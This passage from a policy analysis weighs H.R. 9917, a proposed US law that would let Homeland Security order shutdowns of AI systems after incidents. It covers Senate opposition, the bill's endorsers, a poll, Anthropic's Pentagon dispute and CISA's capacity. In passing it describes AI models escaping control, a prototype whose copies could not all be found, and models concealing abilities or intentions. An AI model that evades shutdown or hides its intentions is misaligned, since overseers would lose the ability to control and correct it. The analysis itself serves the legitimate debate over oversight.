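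Paul also objected to the procedure. WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the floor. He wanted to hear from people in the industry first. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026) adds his warning that acting before Congress understands the technology could kill innovation. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay.

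Kennedy told Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for acting on AI, although one senator's objection doesn't show that a majority opposes kill switches. *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (Lower, 2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that Republican leaders were dismissing alarm about AI as a political hoax. The day before Paul's objection, senators of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to move, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment." Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to the budget and election security, which Congress had not finished either.

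Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a Democratic House cannot enact Lieu's bill without Republican senators. Luna's support is evidence that some Republicans outside the original partnership are interested, but in the Senate, Kennedy could not get even the version that gives the government no power past his own party.

### Who supports the bill, and why

Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced. Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. The fifth entry on its list is "AI and National Security Lead", which is Hamza Chaudhry's job title at the Future of Life Institute. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* names the institute itself.

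Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, argues that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes control, and that this bill would. OpenAI's difficulty in finding every copy of its research prototype supports his argument.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in riskier markets. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. He may be right about the switch itself, but if it is good for business, companies have a reason to build one without a law, as OpenAI did with Control Room. His argument also does little to justify the government's power to use the switch, which could make some customers more nervous.

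Chaudhry supports the bill on national security grounds. He expects advanced models to run cyberattacks at machine speed and soon to give real help with chemical and biological weapons. The bill would do less about these threats than his endorsement suggests, because it mainly covers a model's own behavior. If a terrorist got help from a model that was otherwise working normally, the government would probably have to wait for deaths or damage before it could order a shutdown.

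Some of the bill's supporters say it does too little. Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls it "a great step in the right direction" but says Congress still has to deal with the risk that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. People who share that fear think it would be too late to act after an incident, which is why Sanders and Casar want a ban instead.

Lieu presents the bill's limited reach as an advantage. In an August CNBC interview reproduced by his office, he compared the bill to crash testing. The comparison doesn't help him much, because manufacturers crash-test a car before they sell it and H.R. 9917 requires no tests. His planned testing bill would fit the comparison better.

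In urging support for the bill, 5 Calls, which helps people phone their representatives, cites a July open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies said that AI was developing faster than people could understand or control it. The letter is evidence that people in the industry are concerned about the problem, but not that they support this bill.

### How much the 86% poll proves

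The sponsors say that 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, support requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability." They attribute the figure to recent polling by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter AI regulation. Their announcement does not give the question, the number of people asked or the date.

The sample size is the least important of these omissions. If the institute asked 1,000 randomly chosen voters, the margin of error at 86% would be only about two percentage points. The wording could matter far more. Most people will agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, especially if the question doesn't mention any drawbacks. Support might be much lower for letting a cabinet secretary switch off a service that hospitals use. The date matters too, because a poll taken just after news of a rogue AI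 would probably find more support than one taken a month earlier.

Even at face value, the result covers only half the bill, the requirement for a "guaranteed shutdown capability". Kennedy's bill also requires one, but lets the company control the switch. As the sponsors describe it, the poll does not cover the Secretary's power to issue orders, the penalties or the choice of the Department of Homeland Security. It is reasonable to conclude that the basic idea is popular with both parties' voters, but the exact figure of 86% deserves little weight until the wording of the question is available.

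### Whether an order could punish a company

An emergency order could take away a company's main product overnight, and a hostile official might want to use one for that purpose. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon gives this worry a real basis. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

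The courts have so far disagreed about it. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

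The California decision is evidence that officials may use a security power against a company because of what it has said. The appeals decision shows how hard that can be to prove when the government gives a security reason and judges are willing to accept it. Neither court interpreted H.R. 9917, but both decisions are relevant to how much a right to go to court would protect a company.

Lieu and Moran's bill offers some protection against abuse, since it requires a covered incident and a proportionate response and lets the company go to court. But even trivial concealment can count as an incident, so an official looking for a pretext for a shutdown would often find one. Requiring written reasons and evidence of serious danger before any shutdown would make abuse harder without much hindering the response to a real emergency.

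The appeals ruling also creates a problem for the bill. The majority treated a supplier's influence over its models as a danger to the military, while H.R. 9917 would require large suppliers to keep a strong form of that influence, the ability to cut off any account. That would include the Pentagon's account if it uses a hosted model. Congress could write separate rules for military systems, perhaps giving the government control of the switch.

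Foreign governments have a similar fear about Washington. The day before the bill was introduced, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, according to Politico. A law with that phrase in its title would make their job harder. But the bill's provisions might alarm allies less than the June export order did, because they require an incident first.

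### Deadlines, disclosure and CISA's capacity

Vague triggers could discourage companies from looking for problems. Companies have to report only the incidents they know about, so a company that monitors poorly would have less to report and less reason to fear an order. The bill partly counters this by keeping reports confidential and giving credit for voluntary disclosure. A requirement to monitor models, which the bill lacks, would reduce the advantage of not looking.

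The bill excludes structured testing, so its vague wording puts research at less risk than it might seem. The exclusion would normally cover a laboratory that deliberately provokes a model into hiding its abilities in order to study how it does so. It is less clear how the bill would apply to a company that encounters the same behavior while using the model for ordinary work.

The 90-day deadlines look unworkable, because CISA would have to finish both rules in the same three months. If the agency allowed 30 days for public comment, it would have 60 days to draft the rules, get them approved and respond to the comments. It could put temporary rules into force first and take comments later, but a company could sue over the lack of comment beforehand. The yearly updates would also leave staff little time to see how one version worked before they began the next.

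A first deadline of one year would be more realistic and would not delay the Secretary's emergency power. The complaint that the penalties are ruinous applies mostly to companies near the revenue threshold, since the largest developers could afford them.

CISA would also need different skills from those it uses to help companies defend their networks. Its staff would have to judge whether a model had hidden an intention or pursued a goal of its own, and inspect a developer's systems to confirm that every copy had stopped. Much of the government's experience of testing advanced models is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The required consultation with Commerce would give CISA advice but not a permanent team.

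There is still a case for CISA, because it already works with companies that have been attacked and might hear from a victim like Hugging Face before the developer knows anything is wrong. Commerce could lend it testers faster than CISA could train its own, and Congress could write that into the bill. If CISA gets no extra staff, the broad reporting duty could take up the time of the people who would have to handle an emergency.

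### The White House and the developers

President Trump's formal policy has relied on voluntary cooperation. His June 2 executive order asked companies to let the government examine models' hacking abilities up to 30 days before a wider release, and on August 4 the White House met AI companies to discuss a framework for those reviews. The administration has also used compulsion, though, as it did against Anthropic in June. H.R. 9917 would give it a clearer shutdown power but also more procedure to follow, so its past conduct doesn't show whether it would welcome the bill. The administration has monitored the Hugging Face incident and objected to talk of a "kill switch" abroad, but neither is a position on H.R. 9917.

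The developers' public statements are mostly about other proposals. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said in June that it accepts a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair and factual process. That doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting H.R. 9917, which applies only after an incident. According to an Anadolu Ajansı headline, an Anthropic co-founder suggested that an emergency shutdown button could become mandatory, but this prediction doesn't amount to an endorsement.

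According to Stanciuc, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said on September 12 that the industry must slow down, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never seen an industry ask for regulation like this.

However, agreeing to slow down is easier than accepting a switch that someone else controls, because a company that slows itself can also decide when to speed up again. Politico and Roll Call's reports on the bill's launch quote its sponsors and advocacy groups, but no developer. At a hearing, committee members could ask the companies whether they would accept an order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, and what they would need to obey it.
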